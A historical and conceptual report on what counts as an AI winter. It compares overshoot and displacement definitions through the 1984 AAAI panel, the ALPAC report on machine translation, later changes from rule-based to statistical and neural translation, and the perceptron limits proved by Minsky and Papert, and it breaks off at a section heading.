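# What counts as an AI winter: a bust after hype, or replacement by a better technique

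## What an AI winter is, and two ways to define it

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest decline, either across artificial intelligence (AI) or in one approach within it. Popular histories usually count two major winters, the first in the mid-1970s (though at least one historian denies that it happened) and the second from the late 1980s. The phrase plays on "nuclear winter", the worldwide cooling that scientists in the early 1980s thought a nuclear war might cause. AI researchers adopted it during a boom, when some of them had started to worry about how the boom would end.

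Most writers include a cause in their definition of an AI winter. Under this overshoot definition, a winter is the bust that follows a boom, when promises and investment have run ahead of results and funding falls. The rival displacement definition, which has no well-known advocate, holds that disappointment alone is not enough, and that an approach enters a winter only when something better takes its money and people. To predict the next winter, someone who holds the overshoot definition will watch the gap between what companies promise and what they deliver, while someone who holds the displacement definition will accept quite a large gap and watch for a rival technique.

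In this report, a technique is a way of building AI systems, not the whole field, a company or a product. Three techniques matter for this history.

In symbolic AI, people write programs using explicit symbols, rules and logical search. A program that plans a robot's movements, for instance, holds a list of facts about the room and searches possible actions until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal.

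An expert system is a symbolic program that applies rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task, such as diagnosing blood infections. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how builders interview the specialists, write candidate rules, run them on test cases, and go back to the specialists whenever the rules give a wrong answer.

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Training strengthens or weakens the connections until the outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody writes the rules, it is hard to say what any single connection stands for.

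### The panel of 1984

The term "AI winter" goes back to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. At the time, expert systems were selling, large companies were setting up AI groups, and governments were spending heavily. Japan had its Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build a new kind of computer around AI. The United States had answered with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. *AI Magazine* printed a transcript the following year as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

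Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened the session with a worst case set five years in the future. The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its self-driving vehicles do not work. The Japanese government gets out of computing. Every startup fails, and Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other big companies lose interest. After the backlash, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers rename their projects. McDermott said this was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", so the phrase was already in use. He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was likely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to keep it unlikely.

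Of the five people who answered him, Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most worried. Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Exxon and others were starting AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. Schank predicted that these groups would produce less than their companies expected, and that the company presidents would then complain in Washington to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the officials who understood the research. He thought this could happen even if AI was capable of delivering, as long as it delivered late. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years, and he now acknowledged that he had not.

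The others were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, whose name is missing from the published byline, expected a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would hold up and probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrinks a little without bursting. Mitch Waldrop, a reporter at *Science*, thought serious decision-makers were more sensible than the researchers believed. He told the audience to pay as much attention to the public's fears about computers as to its hopes. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had designed R1, the best-known commercial expert system of the time, and doubted that disappointed people would withdraw their support at all.

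The warning came from Schank and, with his caveat about likelihood, from Drew McDermott, but later accounts have muddled this. *AI Winter* (2021), an entry in an encyclopedia edited by Michael Klein and Philip Frana, credits the phrase to Schank and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. A 2014 copy of the online article *AI winter* has the same two men warning the meeting. Other retellings replace Minsky with John McDermott. Minsky was not on the panel, and his name comes up because Waldrop mentions that the two of them had just taken part in a seminar that Isaac Asimov ran in New York state. John McDermott was on the panel but argued the other side. Probably someone mixed up the two McDermotts.

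The same accounts associate the term with a chain reaction in which pessimism among AI researchers spreads to the press, then funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. The encyclopedia entry attributes this "domino effect" to Daniel Crevier, a Canadian AI researcher who published a history of the field in 1993. Nobody on the panel described that sequence, and it fits badly with Schank's remarks. He called the press completely irrelevant, and his chain begins with corporate customers who do not get what they paid for. Anyone looking for early signs of a winter would have to choose between the two versions, because the researchers whose mood turns first in Crevier's may be the last to notice in Schank's.

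### The overshoot definition

A clear version of the first definition comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She describes the history of the field as an alternation of "AI springs" and "AI winters", and her cycle makes up the first five of these six steps:

1. A technique produces what looks like a breakthrough.
2. Researchers predict rapid progress, commercial success and, before long, "true" AI.
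3. Governments and companies catch the enthusiasm and pay for a great deal of research and development.
4. Progress stalls.
5. The enthusiasm, the funding and the jobs dry up.
6. Spending then stays below what the technique deserved, judging by what it later achieved.

Mitchell gives several examples of step two. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, predicted that laboratories would produce something close to the robots of science fiction in ten or fifteen years. The first winter she describes followed the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which set out the limits of the simplest neural networks, and two hostile government reports of the early 1970s. The second followed the 1980s boom in expert systems, which turned out to be brittle.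 They often failed in situations that their rules did not cover, because the specialists whose knowledge they encoded had relied on common sense that nobody had written down.

She attributes the repeated overconfidence to people misunderstanding intelligence, and she lists four mistakes. They take success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. They assume that what is easy for a person will be easy for a machine. They give programs and tests names like "understanding" and then take the names literally. And they suppose that intelligence doesn't need a body. On this account, most of the overpromising is sincere, which would explain why it recurs among people who know the history. In mid-2021 she expected the cycle to continue.

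The definition is weak where it moves from step four, disappointment, to step five, withdrawal. Mitchell's use of the 1984 panel happens to hide this weakness. She quotes Drew McDermott's worst case with a bracketed substitution, so that "[funding] collapses miserably" when autonomous vehicles fail. In the transcript, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses, and the money for AI disappears later, after the startups have failed and the big companies have lost interest. Those are separate events, and how the first leads to the second needs explaining. Her quotation also leaves out that McDermott thought this scenario improbable.

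John McDermott argued on the panel that customers who discovered their beliefs about AI were false would become better informed and carry on, as long as a reasonable share of the systems turned out to be useful. He applied this to four false beliefs: that AI programs are more capable than they are, that a one-day tutorial is enough training to build one, that every project will succeed, and that a finished system will never make a mistake. An audience member objected that the companies with the most money to spend were the ones training their staff from a book and a tutorial, and that they did have high expectations.

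Events in the late 1980s went against John McDermott's forecast. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert-system software shrank. But a modified version of his argument still holds. According to Communications of the ACM, companies that bought systems to automate expertise found that they had to hire new experts to maintain them. Those customers had indeed become better informed, and what they learned gave them a reason to leave the market. A market can shrink because buyers feel cheated or because they have worked out the running costs, and the overshoot definition covers both cases without distinguishing them.

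Step six, underinvestment, implies that cutting funding was a mistake, and it is also the hardest step to establish. Mitchell dates deep neural networks (networks with many layers of units) to the 1970s, says that they remained a backwater until about 2010, and credits them with all the major AI advances of the following decade. Declining to fund them therefore looks like a huge mistake, but she also says that their later success depended on huge datasets from the Web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. More money in 1975 might have produced the training methods sooner, but it would not have produced the Web. It is therefore unclear how much of the low spending was an error, and nobody could have known at the time. Underinvestment makes more sense as a possible harm caused by a winter than as a test for whether one occurred.

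### The displacement definition

No well-known author seems to define an AI winter as the replacement of one technique by a better one. This definition is a reconstruction based on material from people who were making other points.

One of them, in the audience in Austin, asked the panel about technologies that had run into dead ends, such as dirigibles and external combustion engines. He added a little later that such technologies can carry on at a very low level, and that lighter-than-air craft still exist but are not a major commercial force. He did not say why these machines had faded. The natural explanation is that people still wanted to travel, and aeroplanes and petrol engines did the job better. Airships had some spectacular accidents, but these probably don't explain the decline, because aeroplanes had them too and kept their passengers.

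In a blog post about what would happen if an AI bubble burst, Carlos Fenollosa argues that models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek already do useful work and will not vanish if investors stop providing capital. In his scenario, researchers would try to make smaller models with the same power or look for more efficient designs. So investment could crash while the technique stayed in daily use. Fenollosa uses the word "winter" for earlier halts in investment and does not define it by replacement, but under the replacement definition his scenario would not count as a winter.

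The replacement definition has a weaker and a stronger version. Under the weaker one, an approach goes into winter only when a better one has drawn away its money and people. Under the stronger one, every such replacement is also a winter. A single collapse with no better technique in sight would refute both. The stronger version also counts as winters some events that hardly anyone calls by that name. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. The stronger version makes this a winter for hand-written grammar rules, though most people in the field would call it progress.

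Under the displacement definition, a superior alternative is another way of doing the same job that its users judge better at the time, by a specific measure such as accuracy or cost. It has to do the same job because money that leaves one project nearly always goes to something else, and if any destination counted, almost every budget cut would be a displacement. For example, when DARPA lost faith in the Strategic Computing Initiative, it redirected its computing research towards high-performance machines for numerical work. The agency preferred the new programme, but a fast machine for numerical work does not do what a vision system or an expert system does, so it was not a superior alternative. Users have to judge the alternative better at the time because a technique that proved better thirty years later cannot have drawn anyone away when the money left.

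The definitions come apart in cases like these:

| What happens | Overshoot | Displacement (necessary) | Displacement (necessary and sufficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises outrun results and money leaves; nothing better exists | Winter | No winter | No winter |
| Promises outrun results and money leaves for a better technique | Winter | Can be a winter | Winter |
| A better technique takes over an approach that nobody had oversold | No winter | Can be a winter | Winter |
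| A general budget cut removes the money; no hype, no rival | No winter | No winter | No winter |

The last row is a problem for both definitions, because a researcher who has just lost a laboratory to a general budget cut would expect that to count as a winter.

The ideas closest to the displacement definition come from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), argued that scientists keep a ruling theory despite its problems until they have another to adopt, and that they decide to reject the old theory and accept the new one together. Imre Lakatos, in a 1970 essay, held that no experiment refutes a theory until a better theory exists. He required the better theory to predict something new, account for what the old one got right, and have some of its new predictions confirmed. Replacing "theory" with "technique" and "believe" with "fund"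 in these arguments gives something close to the weaker displacement definition.

The analogy fails in an important way. A physicist needs some theory of motion to do physics, so she will keep a bad one rather than have none, but a government with no satisfactory AI technique can spend its money on something else, such as roads. Kuhn allowed that trouble alone might drive a scientist out of science and into another occupation. Lakatos thought that people might reasonably stay with a research programme that had stopped predicting anything new, but he wrote in 1971 that research foundations should refuse them money. So the analogy works fairly well for researchers, who mostly want to keep doing research and need something to do it with. It is much weaker for funders and companies, and winters are largely about what they do.

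The Austin panel, however, also heard about a downturn in mathematics, which nothing had replaced. A mathematician in the audience recalled that American universities could not produce enough mathematics PhDs in the early 1960s, but that by the late 1960s many new PhDs could not find work in mathematics at all. He offered this as comfort to young AI researchers and advised them to call themselves computer scientists if things went badly.

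### Definition, cause, and what is in winter

A defender of the displacement definition can tell the mathematician that the episode was a slump rather than a winter because no replacement came, but this makes "no winter without a replacement" true by definition, so no episode could count against it. The overshoot definition has the same problem. If inflated promises are part of what "winter" means, then it is no discovery that they came before every winter.

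It is safer to define an AI winter separately from its causes. In a conversation among seven researchers published by AIhub (2020), Oskar von Stryk suggested three possible meanings of "AI winter": cooling of overheated expectations, falling funding, or a lack of progress. Steve Hanson thought that people usually mean the second, with funding drying up "in all directions". That definition doesn't specify a cause, so overshoot and displacement become rival explanations of the same kind of event, and evidence can favour either or neither.

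An AI winter could well be neither a bust after hype nor replacement by a better technique. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises three conditions that the computer scientist James Hendler blamed for the winter of the 1980s. First, American government funding had fallen in the 1970s, but the effect arrived five to ten years late because approved projects ran on. Second, AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems, which were working in industry, and turned to subjects where they had made less progress. Third, the hardware for running AI programs had become much cheaper. Overpromising plays some part in the first condition, since Hendler traced the cuts to complaints about unmet promises, but it has little to do with the other two. The third involves a kind of displacement, but of machines rather than a technique. In the AIhub conversation, Sabine Hauert raised another possible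 cause, regulation and public resistance, which Hanson doubted.

The order of events can help separate the explanations. Communications of the ACM describes AI after the crash as more varied than before, because loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones: robots that reacted to their surroundings without planning every move, programs that improved through a process modelled on evolution, and methods that reasoned with probabilities. If that is right, several of the alternatives flourished because of the bust, and so cannot have caused it. Probabilistic methods are harder to place, because Judea Pearl was developing his probabilistic networks by the mid-1980s and published his main book on them in 1988, so they were available as funding declined. Their availability doesn't show that they drew anyone away from expert systems at that point.

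The answer changes again with what is supposed to be in winter. The years after 1987 give four different readings:

- The field: combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 and did not reach bottom until about 1999. University courses in AI survived, though, and in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- The technique: programmers went on automating decisions with hand-written rules through the 1990s, under the label "business logic".
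- The product: startups that sold expert-system software saw their sales slump, and investors stopped backing new ones.
- The name: in a large collection of English texts, mentions of "artificial intelligence" had dropped by 2010 to less than a third of their peak. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, she was advised to keep the term off her job applications.

The term "AI" can fall out of favor well before work in the field declines, or even if it never does. At the 1984 panel, during the boom, a man from a Fortune 50 company said his group of four was already trying to drop the term "AI" and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" to keep expectations down.

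Displacement is easiest to apply to a technique, since techniques compete to do the same job. It is hard to apply to the whole field, because a better technique for building AI would normally be AI too, and the field would simply have changed its methods. The exception is when the people with the better technique do not call it AI. IBM's speech-recognition group, which replaced linguistic rules with statistics, did not regard its work as AI, and Mitchell recalls that people in machine learning were quick to distance themselves from a discredited field. If these people are not counted as AI researchers, the field shrank, but if they are, much of the winter looks like a change of method.

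### Four questions for each case

Arguments about AI winters in general tend to go unresolved, because each side can pick the episode and the level of analysis that suit it. Asking the same four questions about every episode makes it harder to be selective in this way.

1. Did promises exceed results?
2. What money fell, and by how much?
3. Was a superior alternative available, and did money and people move to it?
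4. Did the abandoned technique later return?

Showing that researchers overpromised requires a dated promise and a result to compare it with, as with Simon's twenty-year forecast, which ran out in 1980. But overpromising alone doesn't identify a winter, because researchers did it in good years as well as bad ones, and Simon's forecast did no visible harm to funding in 1961. The overshoot definition also requires that funders noticed the failure and cut the money because of it.

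Answering the second question requires a named funder, a pair of years and, where figures exist, a drawdown, which is the percentage fall in yearly investment from its previous peak (a fall of half is one workable threshold). Vague talk of money "drying up" often refers to a cut to just one programme. When an audience member in Austin asked about the severe cuts to DARPA's speech-recognition research in the 1970s, Ohlander replied that the agency had given up that programme in favour of newer interests but kept most of its AI research intact, though he admitted he had heard this second-hand. If he was right, the winter was largely confined to speech recognition.

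The third condition requires that a better technique was available, and that people thought it was better, before or while funders withdrew. A better technique that attracted no one meets only the first part of this condition.

The fourth question is the only one that nobody can answer at the time. Abandoning a technique was perhaps sensible if it never returns. A technique that does return may have been underfunded, or it may have needed faster computers and more data. Distinguishing the two requires asking what extra money could have achieved in the years when there was none.

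## Machine translation: a funding collapse in 1966, then two changes of method

Machine translation is the oldest of the cases, and it is convenient for comparing the two definitions because the task has stayed the same since the 1950s. American funding for it collapsed in the mid-1960s, when there was no better approach to replace it. The method later changed twice, and funding seems to have continued.

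### The promises of 1954

On 7 January 1954 an IBM 701 computer in New York translated Russian sentences into English in front of scientists, officials and reporters. Georgetown University supplied the linguistics and IBM the programming. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), puts the number of sentences at more than sixty. Paul Garvin, the linguist who worked out the rules, printed 49 sentences years later, and some accounts give that number instead. The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, with word stems and endings counted separately.

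The rules worked through number codes attached to the dictionary entries. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "angle" or "coal", so a code in its entry made the program check the ending. A second code then selected "angle" for *-a* or "coal" for *-ya*. Other codes swapped two words or left one out. The historian John Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, shows that the designers fitted many of the codes to particular sentences, especially the ones on law and politics that the journalists liked best. The program did not identify nouns, verbs or clauses, and none of the sentences was a question or contained a negative. With a bigger dictionary it could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same pattern, but not much else.

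Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he predicted that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three years", and he thought a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical writing. IBM told the *New York Times* that it would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years (Plumb, 1954).

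Funding came more slowly than publicity. Georgetown received no government money until June 1956, when it got $100,000, most of it from the CIA. Hutchins thinks the Soviet Union's interest in the subject prompted the grant. The best record of the spending is an appendix to *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a committee set up to advise the funding agencies. The appendix gives a total of $19.8 million by 1965. In a later article, *ALPAC* (1996), Hutchins argues that $12–13 million is closer to the true figure for American research on translation, since the $19.8 million includes a British group, a linguistics project at the University of Pennsylvania and, probably, a good deal of computer equipment for the Air Force.

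### What the committee compared

The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA had asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. The members agreed that an agency could support this research either as science or because it promised cheaper or better translation soon. They decided that the agencies had given most of the money for the second reason, so they compared the machines with human translators.

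The committee first asked whether anyone needed machine translation. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. In Washington, 523 translators had registered with the employment service, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee was "puzzled" that agencies wanted to mechanise a small and already depressed trade.

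On cost, the committee imagined an agency whose fifty analysts read 11 million words of Russian a year, and estimated what it would pay for each kind of translation:

| Source of the translations | Yearly cost | Quality, as the committee judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine output, corrected by people | $400,000 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
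| Translators using computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
| Machine output, uncorrected | Over $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |

Uncorrected output looks like a bargain here, but the committee argued that it wasted the readers' time. Its formula for the saving on every 1,000 Russian words was

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for the machine and the human version. The committee used $21.60 and $7.63 for the two costs, $10 for the hour, and 0.16 and 0.08 hours for the reading times. The saving is then $13.97 minus 80 cents per reader, and it disappears at the eighteenth reader. One agency distributed most of its translations in 175 copies,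 which on this reckoning means a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words.

This calculation is less reliable than it looks. It counts one reader for every copy, although the same report recommends a study to guard against translations that nobody reads. The doubled reading time comes from the committee's own experiment, but another study cited in the report found readers of raw output only 21 percent slower. With that figure, the machine would pay for itself up to somewhere between 65 and 85 readers. But those readers also scored 25 to 29 percent lower on comprehension, which the formula leaves out.

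Machine translation was also slow to deliver finished documents. The Air Force's system at Wright-Patterson base translated more than 7,500 words an hour, but an average document took 109 days to come back. Outside contractors would have taken about 75 days. Most of the delay came from correcting the output, reinserting figures and equations, and waiting in queues between steps.

John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book. He had 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, and 18 people who read it well, rate the sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. The undergraduates' average ratings were 7.36 to 8.30 for the human versions and 4.73 to 5.72 for the machine versions. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". The report also prints samples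 of four systems' translations of the same article about space biology, including one that rendered the Russian for guinea pigs, literally "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets".

Hutchins objects to a different comparison. The committee set these samples beside the cleaner sentences of 1954, inviting readers to conclude that the field had gone backwards, but the 1954 program had to translate only sentences its designers had chosen. He also faults the committee for considering only Russian and the needs of American agencies, when businesses elsewhere had many other languages to translate. Still, he accepts that the translations were poor and did not justify the money.

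### What happened to the money

The committee found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended supporting linguistics as a science, including work with computers, and practical improvements to translation, such as better glossaries and faster production. In a letter printed with the report, Pierce suggested that $2.5 to $3 million a year would be reasonable for computational linguistics. That is more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year, so saving money can't have been the committee's main aim. The translation projects still lost their funding.

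Machine translation projects had started to lose funding before the ALPAC report came out in November 1966. The entries in its spending appendix add up to roughly $4.1 million for fiscal 1964 and $1.5 million for fiscal 1965, a fall of more than 60 percent while the committee was still working. This probably overstates the change, because the Air Force spent an unusual amount in 1964 and some NSF grants covered more than one year. Spending in 1965 was about 30 percent lower than in 1963. But several projects had already closed by the time the report appeared. Georgetown had received nothing since 1963, and the projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had also ended.

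A long decline followed. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's findings in *Science*, found that only a few American institutions still had projects. Slocum (1985) counts three government-funded projects in 1973 and none by late 1975. Lehmann, in *Machine Translation Resurrected*, remembers an abrupt cut, after which the NSF ignored the subject until 1985, although his own project at the University of Texas survived until 1975. The report probably did more to keep funding from recovering than to start its decline.

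### Do human translators count as a superior alternative?

No rival program existed in 1966, so the funding collapse was not a winter under the displacement definition unless human translators count as the better technique. There is a case for counting them, because they did the same job and the committee judged them better by stated measures of cost and quality, as the definition requires.

But the research money does not seem to have gone to human translators. The committee reported that it had not met a single intelligence organisation asking for more money for human translation, and it saw no need for more translators. The existence of human translators also can't explain the timing, because they were just as available in 1956, when the agencies were readily funding machine translation. By 1966 the agencies had waited ten years for the machines to catch up and the machines had not done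 so, which is the overshoot explanation.

Counting people as the alternative would also remove most of the displacement definition's content. AI programs usually try to do something that people already do, so nearly every program that fails leaves a superior alternative in place. "Replaced by something better" would then mean little more than "not good enough to be worth paying for", and the two definitions would cover almost the same winters. A defender who wants to keep the definitions distinct should restrict displacement to rival techniques. But 1966 then looks like a straightforward winter with no displacement, which is the counterexample that refutes even the weaker version of the definition.

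Funders dropped machine translation because it had disappointed them, but users behaved more as the displacement definition would predict, and kept it where nothing else served them as well. Slocum says that government agencies went on using it through the 1970s because nothing else gave them information from Russian sources as quickly. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, reports that scientists at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, preferred the machine version when offered a choice. This seems to conflict with the 109-day delay at Wright-Patterson, but most of that delay came after the computer had finished, and a scientist who wanted the gist could presumably read the raw output.

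It is hard to say how much the funding cut held back research. Troike thought the cut was unjustified on the evidence but "timely", because the existing programs had nearly exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day allowed. The technique came back in the 1980s, when, according to Hutchins in *Machine Translation*, research revived, mainly with "transfer" systems. These use rules to analyse the source sentence, convert its structure into one that suits the other language, and generate the new sentence. When Slocum (1985) surveyed the field, the Japanese and European governments were subsidising it heavily and the American government was paying nothing.

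### From rules to statistics

Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM described a program without any such rules in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). To translate a French sentence f, the program searches for the English sentence e that gives the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e). P(e) is the probability that someone would write e, which the program estimates from how often each English word follows another. P(f | e) is the probability that f is a translation of e, which it estimates from matching English and French sentences in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. It starts by allowing any English word in a pair of sentences to have produced any of the French words. It then counts the likely word pairings, revises its probabilities and counts again. *Impôt* often appears in sentences whose English versions contain "tax", so the probability of that pairing rises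 without anyone entering it by hand.

The first results were modest. On 73 new sentences, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 English words, Brown and his colleagues judged 48 percent of the translations acceptable. In 1993 ARPA, as DARPA was then called, tested a later version called Candide against Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. On a scale from 0 to 1, Candide scored higher for fluency (0.580 against 0.540) but lower for conveying the meaning (0.670 against 0.743). Statistical systems improved as researchers gave them more text and had them translate short phrases instead of single words. In 2007 Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system, completing a change that had taken most of twenty years.

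### From statistics to neural networks

The second change, to neural translation, was much quicker. A neural system turns the words of the source sentence into lists of numbers and produces the translation one word at a time. At each step it calculates which source words matter most for the next word, a mechanism called attention, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. Training makes the words that human translators chose more probable. A single network learns word choice, word order and fluency together, whereas a statistical system has a separate part for each. Neural networks came back into favour after one won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014, and their system roughly matched a standard statistical one.

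Google switched to neural translation in 2016. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Yonghui Wu and colleagues had people rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the average rose from 4.885 for the old system to 5.428 for the new one, while human translators scored 5.504. From Chinese to English, it rose from 3.694 to 4.263, while humans scored 4.636. The paper reports a 60 percent reduction in errors, which means that the new system closed about 60 percent of the gap between the old one and human translators. The gains depended on having plenty of training text. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles found in 2017 that, for English and Spanish, a neural system trained on less than about 15 million words did worse than a statistical one.

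### Why neither change was a winter for the field

The four questions get rather different answers for the three episodes:

| | The cut around 1966 | Rules to statistics, about 1990 to 2007 | Statistics to neural networks, about 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did promises exceed results? | Yes. Dostert's forecast ran out in 1959, and in 1966 the output still needed correcting | Sometimes for rules; IBM's group claimed little at first | Not obviously, for either technique |
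| What money fell? | US government funds, by over 60 percent from 1964 to 1965, and to nothing by late 1975 | None in the US, where support restarted; one large European project ended | No known fall |
| Was there a superior alternative, and did money and people move to it? | Only human translators, and research money did not move to them | Yes, though at first only for fluency; the move was gradual | Yes, by human ratings; they moved within a few years |
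| Did the abandoned technique return? | Yes, in the 1980s | Only in niches | No |

Evidence about funding during the first change of method is limited. American government funding could not fall in the late 1980s because there wasn't any. When ARPA began funding machine translation again in the early 1990s, it supported both IBM's statistical project and one that relied on hand-built knowledge, so it added a technique without yet abandoning the old one. The best candidate for a funding loss is Eurotra, the European Community's rule-based project, which ended in 1992 without a working system. But statistical translation had not clearly beaten any other method by then, so Eurotra looks more like a project that disappointed than one displaced by a better technique.

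Nobody seems to have compiled a yearly funding total for the second change like the one in the 1966 report, but the limited evidence suggests that funding did not fall. Google paid for both the old system and its replacement. In 2017 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a new programme that relied on machine translation for languages with little available text.

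If displacement were sufficient for a winter of the field, machine translation should have had one around 2016, when a better technique almost completely replaced statistical translation. Instead, the service improved and its funders continued to support it. The stronger displacement definition still holds if the winter is attributed to statistical translation and not to the field. But it is then useful as a warning to someone who had spent ten years tuning phrase tables, not to an agency deciding whether to keep funding machine translation.

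## Neural networks after 1969: the move to symbolic AI

Popular histories often date the first winter of neural networks from 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of the simplest neural networks. Interest returned in the 1980s. The episode seems to fit the displacement definition only partly. Symbolic AI, a rival technique, was attracting money and people at the time, but many researchers had left neural networks before the book appeared, and symbolic programs were mostly good at different tasks.

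### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In *The Perceptron* (1958), Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, asked in what form the brain stores information and how that information affects recognition. His answer was a network with three sets of units. A grid of light sensors, the "retina", sends signals through fixed, largely random connections to a layer of association units. These send signals to a response unit, which multiplies each signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold.

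Training changes only the weights leading to the response unit. If the unit gives the right answer, they stay as they are. If it fires when it should not, the weights on the active connections go down, and if it fails to fire when it should, they go up:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + (d − y) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the signal on connection i, d is the desired answer and y the actual one, all 0 or 1. The threshold changes in the same way, but in the opposite direction. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights sorts the examples correctly, this rule finds one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky later admitted that he had not believed this at first.

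The Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, presented it to the press in July 1958. A perceptron simulated on an IBM computer classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of its field, and was correct 97 times. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt's own forecasts were milder, but he said that later perceptrons would recognise people and read handwriting. A year later he wrote that the machine was capable of original ideas.

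The fullest account of what followed is Olazaran's thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which is based on interviews with many of the people involved. Olazaran points out that the machine in the demonstration had not learned what a square was. It treated two pictures as similar if they covered much the same part of the retina, so it could tell left from right but could not have separated squares from triangles of the same size scattered over both sides.

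Rosenblatt knew that the perceptron had limits. In his 1962 book, he called it "first and foremost a brain model" and listed fifteen unsolved problems. He was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognizing relations such as one object being inside another. He also complained that the press had covered the 1958 announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

### What Minsky and Papert proved

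The best-known limitation involves a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it computes AND, firing only when both inputs are on. No choice of weights makes it compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which should fire when exactly one input is on. That would require all of the following:

- Both inputs off, no firing: t ≥ 0
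- Only the first on, firing: w₁ > t
- Only the second on, firing: w₂ > t
- Both on, no firing: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so there are no suitable weights for training to find.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. If each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output threshold is 0.5, the total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the output unit computes XOR.

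The limits of single units were known before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used XOR as an example in a 1961 review. He noted that networks with enough layers can compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general rule for training the middle layers. The share of logical functions that a single unit can compute falls quickly as inputs are added. It can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four.

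A full perceptron can compute XOR if one of its association units happens to compute the same function as the hidden unit. Minsky and Papert (1969) therefore asked how much of the retina the association units must be connected to. For parity (deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, which with two points is XOR), they proved that at least one association unit must have connections from every point on the retina. For connectedness (deciding whether a figure is all in one piece), the units need connections from more and more points as the retina grows. So a perceptron whose units are each connected to only a small patch will fail at these tasks however many units it has, although an ordinary step-by-step computer program does both easily.

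The theorems in *Perceptrons* still stand. In an online comment posted under his name many years later, Minsky pointed out that better training methods don't refute them, because almost all of the book is about whether suitable weights exist.

Minsky and Papert proved almost nothing about networks with more trainable layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected in a 1970 review that they had mistaken a temporary step for the finished design, and that the abilities of more complex perceptrons were mostly unexplored. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were hopeless. Papert conceded in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that the book had shown much less.

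### Who left, and when

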